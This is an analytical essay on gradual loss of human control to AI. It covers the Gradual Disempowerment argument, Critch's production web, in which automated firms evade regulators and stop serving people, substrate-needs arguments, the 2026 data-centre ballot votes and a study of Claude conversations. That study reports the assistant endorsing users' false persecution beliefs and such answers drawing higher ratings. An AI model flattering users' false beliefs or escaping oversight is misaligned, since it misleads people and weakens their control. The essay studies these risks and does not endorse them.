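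The categories overlap. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, although it had detected her early enough for emergency braking. Engineers had turned that feature off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. This was an accident, and a braver engineer might have prevented it, but the pressure on the whole team made it more likely.

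Floridi's worry about enveloping is structural in this sense, but he doesn't expect it to end in catastrophe. He dismissed talk of a singularity in 2011, and in 2016 his essay for the magazine *Aeon*, *Should We Be Afraid of AI?*, called true AI "utterly implausible". Anyone who links enveloping to a loss of human control is therefore extending his argument to a conclusion he does not want to draw.

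### Gradual disempowerment

The best-developed argument of this kind comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could lose control without any AI system seizing it, in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people a good deal of what they want.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought.
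3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where institutions already reward conduct that harms people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The damage spreads, because companies with economic power can use it to change laws and public opinion.
6. If all these institutions fail people together, people may be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

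The argument depends mostly on its second step. A government that depends on its workers' taxes has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on automated companies to behave similarly. Norway is a partial counterexample because it has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and it still taxes its workers.

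Most people earn the money they spend by working, and their spending influences what gets produced. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, people might still live comfortably on dividends or state payments but lose their influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They call it absolute disempowerment when people cannot meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

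State payments could prevent poverty, but they would make people dependent on a government that needed them less than before. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight and better democratic procedures, but concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

### How enveloping could make people costly to include

Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might stop needing people. Enveloping could also make it more expensive to keep them involved.

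Suppose a company's purchasing process has 20 steps, each done by a different person in half an hour, for a total of ten hours. Replacing one person with a program that takes one minute saves less than 5% of that time. Once programs do 19 of the steps, the process takes 49 minutes, and the remaining person accounts for 30 of them. Replacing her would cut the total by 59%, even though she works as fast as before, because the other steps now take so little time.

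The adapted setting adds further work and delay. If the other 19 steps exchange data in a format made for programs, someone has to prepare a readable version for her and convert her answer back. On a warehouse floor built for robots, the operator has to slow or stop the machines before a person can walk in. Kulveit and colleagues foresee a similar problem in law if AI systems drafted and interpreted most legislation. The rules might come to suit machines, and citizens would need AI to understand them.

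Better AI could also make it easier to keep people involved. AI medical scribes already turn ordinary conversation into formal notes, and a language model could summarise those 19 steps in plain English for almost nothing. The purchasing officer would then depend on the summary to know what mattered. Companies also keep some slow people in the process because somebody wants a human decision, as when an agent has to ask its owner before it spends the owner's money.

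### From bad service to permanent loss of control

People who are badly served have not necessarily lost control. Residents who hate their council's website can elect a different council. To get from one condition to the other, the argument needs several further premises:

1. AI becomes able to do nearly all the work that institutions need, including repairing the adapted settings.
2. Institutions use it in courts, police forces and ministries, where people exercise control, as well as in warehouses.
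3. Votes, laws and property rights fail to protect people whose labour nobody needs.
4. The main institutions fail at about the same time, so none can correct the others.
5. People notice too late, or cannot agree on what to do.
6. People become unable to reverse the changes even by acting together.
7. The AI systems that now run things do not look after people well anyway.

A reader who thought each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all seven at about 21%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how an argument can be plausible at every step and still probably wrong. Even so, a 21% chance that it is right would be alarming.

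The sixth premise is much stronger than lock-in, which requires only that no single party will pay to undo an adaptation. A government can often act where no single company will pay, for example by requiring every bank to keep a counter open. For the loss to be permanent, governments must also be unable or unwilling to act, and voters must be unable to replace them. Enveloping can make reversal more expensive, but that alone cannot establish that governments and voters would fail in these ways. The reasons they would fail have to come from the third and fourth premises, about which we know much less.

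### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) gives a more concrete story. He imagines software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it outperform their competitors, which then adopt it too. Largely automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, and robotic factories build whatever they need. Eventually this network, the "production web", needs nothing from outside. Goods are cheap and the last employees retire on generous terms, so hardly anyone has grounds to sue.

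These firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. The switch is a case of enveloping, since it replaces a setting that people could inspect with one that suits programs. By the time people realise that the firms are not acting in their interests, they depend on the firms for necessities and cannot shut them down. The firms then exhaust or spoil things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

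Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves to keep up. In the banking version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, making one company behave better would not change where the economy was heading, but reducing the competitive pressure on all companies might.

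The ending that recurs across versions of Critch's story is weaker evidence than it may seem, because he chose it. He includes a version in which regulators try harder and fail, but none in which they succeed.

Critics have also asked why an automated firm would work against its own shareholders. A firm whose AI did what the owners wanted could use the same robots, make the same trades and still pay its profits to people, though it might grow more slowly. Suppose one firm reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while another of the same size pays its owners and grows by 8%. After 50 years the first firm is 117 times its original size and the second is 47 times. The second firm's owners are much richer, but its share of the two firms' combined size has fallen from half to 29%. This would be relative disempowerment, and it would become absolute only if the faster-growing firms could outbid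 people for something essential. People who owned no shares would be exposed first.

### Machines that reshape the world to suit hardware

Forrest Landry's "substrate needs" argument is bolder, because it predicts disaster even if designers give the machines good aims. A substrate is the physical material something is made of. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, by Remmelt Ellen, explains the reasoning. Machine parts wear out, so a self-sufficient population of machines would have to run everything from mines to chip factories to replace them. The parts would vary and change over time. If some happened to alter their surroundings in ways that led to more parts like them, those parts would become more common, even if nobody planned it.

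Over many generations of parts, the surroundings would come to suit hardware, in effect making the planet an envelope for machines that nobody designed. Hardware needs different conditions from people. Chipmakers melt silicon at over 1,400°C, and chips run best when very cold, while people need surroundings near room temperature. Landry estimates that self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that no such machine ecosystem could be compatible with biological life, even in principle.

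The temperatures alone do not show much. Workers already stand safely a few metres from furnaces hot enough to kill them, because factories keep the heat inside. Many envelopes, including the dishwasher, hold in harmful conditions the same way. So Landry needs to explain why nobody, including a very capable AI, could keep the harmful conditions contained.

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo's summary of the argument, includes a premise meant to supply this reason. The premise is that keeping a system to its goals against evolutionary pressure takes more control than any system could have. Petillo leaves the proof to others. Several readers who discussed his post identified this premise as the main point of dispute. One objected that small errors need not build up, since engineers use backups to cancel them out. Defenders replied that backups work for simple faults in stable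 systems, but not for unforeseen interactions in machinery that keeps changing. They mentioned the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight despite the procedures meant to prevent it.

That example shows that controls sometimes fail, but not that failures must accumulate until nobody can correct them. In this case, regulators grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them. A commenter on Ellen's essay also suggested that an AI that cared about people could put its factories on other planets, or shut itself down if it found the danger unavoidable. Ellen answered that this assumes an AI could go on caring about people, which he denies.

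The claim of impossibility remains unproved, but it seems right that hardware and people need different things, and that somebody therefore has to defend people's needs wherever the two compete for land, water and power.

### Data centres as a present test

Data centres already compete with people in this way. They are designed around computers and their cooling, with few people inside. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that their electricity use will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3% of world demand. In November 2026 the agency projected about 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030, with AI facilities causing about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

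Globally, that leaves about 97% of electricity for everything else. But data centres cluster, so competition for electricity is much stronger in some districts than in others. The buyers are also companies that sell services to people, not machines acting for themselves, so this is at most an early and partial version of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The evidence on household bills is mixed. PJM, a power market, serves about 67 million people in the eastern United States. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to what the market paid power stations to be available for the year from June 2025, bringing the total to $14.7 billion. The increase is roughly $140 for each resident, though businesses pay part of it. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where demand grew most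 between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Both findings can be right, because a large new customer helps to pay for a grid that has spare capacity but bids up the price of power when supply is short. Shortages may become more common if data centres grow faster than power stations.

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures to restrict the building of data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the votes, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) attributes the results to concern about electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting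 Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds anger about pollution and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought such projects for years.

This looks more like a working correction than drift. People noticed a change to their surroundings, disliked it and used an ordinary vote to restrict it. But a town can vote only on its own land. If a company it turns away builds 20 miles further along the same grid, the town keeps its fields but pays about as much for electricity as if the company had built there. The measures also probably appeared where opponents were already well organised, so 40 out of 41 is a poor guide to national opinion.

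State decisions could have more effect on the total. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the newly elected governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may soon cost the state $3.3 billion. Both are still proposals. If Texas adopts them and the industry moves to a state with looser rules, Critch's story will look more realistic.

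The votes also took place while companies still depended on voters for labor, sales and building permits. They are good evidence that people can correct the process now, but much weaker evidence that people could still do so if AI did nearly all the work.

### Opposition and other objections

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios leave out successful opposition. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that restrains it, so the society they imagine slides towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and sometimes changed their course. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through.

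The charge is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that it may fail because companies can use their wealth to shape law and opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. They also think countries that limit AI may lose ground to countries that don't. These are reasons why resistance could fail, but they aren't enough to show that it probably will. Campaigners eventually won many restrictions on tobacco, for example. Jedlička himself does not find conflict reassuring, since he expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major upheavals before the AI arrives.

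Another objection is that institutions have often served most people badly, so there may be less to lose than the argument's first step implies. Kulveit and colleagues reply in a footnote that they do not claim institutions are just or satisfy everyone. Their argument requires only that some mechanisms now keep institutions partly responsive to people, and that AI could weaken those mechanisms.

The reply is fair, but being needed protects people only if they can leave or refuse to work. Slave owners depended completely on the labour of the people they enslaved, and treated them appallingly. Retired people do little paid work, yet many states spend heavily on their pensions and health care. They have votes, savings and working children, and many people think they deserve support. This suggests that deliberate protections can work even for people whose labour is not much needed. Kulveit and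 colleagues could answer that no state has yet tried this with nearly everyone at once.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) also use the term "disempowerment", but for something they measured in individuals. They studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the study's four authors work for Anthropic. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

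They could rarely observe anyone's real values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for such distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard with only four levels.

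Severe potential for a distorted view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Usually Claude had endorsed something the user already believed, such as a theory that relatives and government agents were persecuting him. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Fewer than one conversation in a thousand contained direct evidence of actual distortion, though that count would have missed users who never came back to express regret.

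Conversations with moderate or severe potential also received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Training assistants on such ratings may encourage the behaviour. Moderate and severe cases became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The kinds of people who sent feedback may have changed.

The study has little to do with whether surroundings still suit people. A woman who cannot get past her doctor's telephone menu would not count as situationally disempowered if she understands her situation and knows what she wants. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish situational disempowerment from the kind in Kulveit's scenario, which they describe as more permanent and structural. They suggest the two could be connected. If people who defer too much to AI outcompete people who work alone, more of the economy's output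 could stop reflecting human values even while humans still had the jobs. The study did not test this.

### What would make the pathway more or less likely

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's and AI's shares of the economy, the proportion of companies' major decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws become. Observations of settings adapted to AI would also help.

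| What to observe | More worrying | Less worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Labour's share falls and nothing replaces it | Wages or widely shared ownership keep up |
| Human approval | Companies drop it for major decisions, or staff approve everything unread | Staff often overrule the system, and their decisions stand |
| Services for people | Counters and telephone lines close despite legal guarantees | They stay open and about as quick as the automated route |
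| Land and energy | Automated firms buy them mainly to supply one another | Firms use them mainly for things people want |
| Restrictions on AI | Places that adopt them lose business and repeal them | They last, or other places copy them |
| Attempts at reversal | Governments with public support try and fail | Governments succeed at a tolerable cost |

Failed reversals would be the most informative evidence, because they bear directly on whether the loss could be permanent. A falling labour share would be harder to interpret, since it could also mean that more people were living comfortably on investments. Within a few years, researchers could use the 40 American restrictions as a test by checking how many are still in force, whether the companies built elsewhere, and what happened to electricity bills in the towns that refused them.
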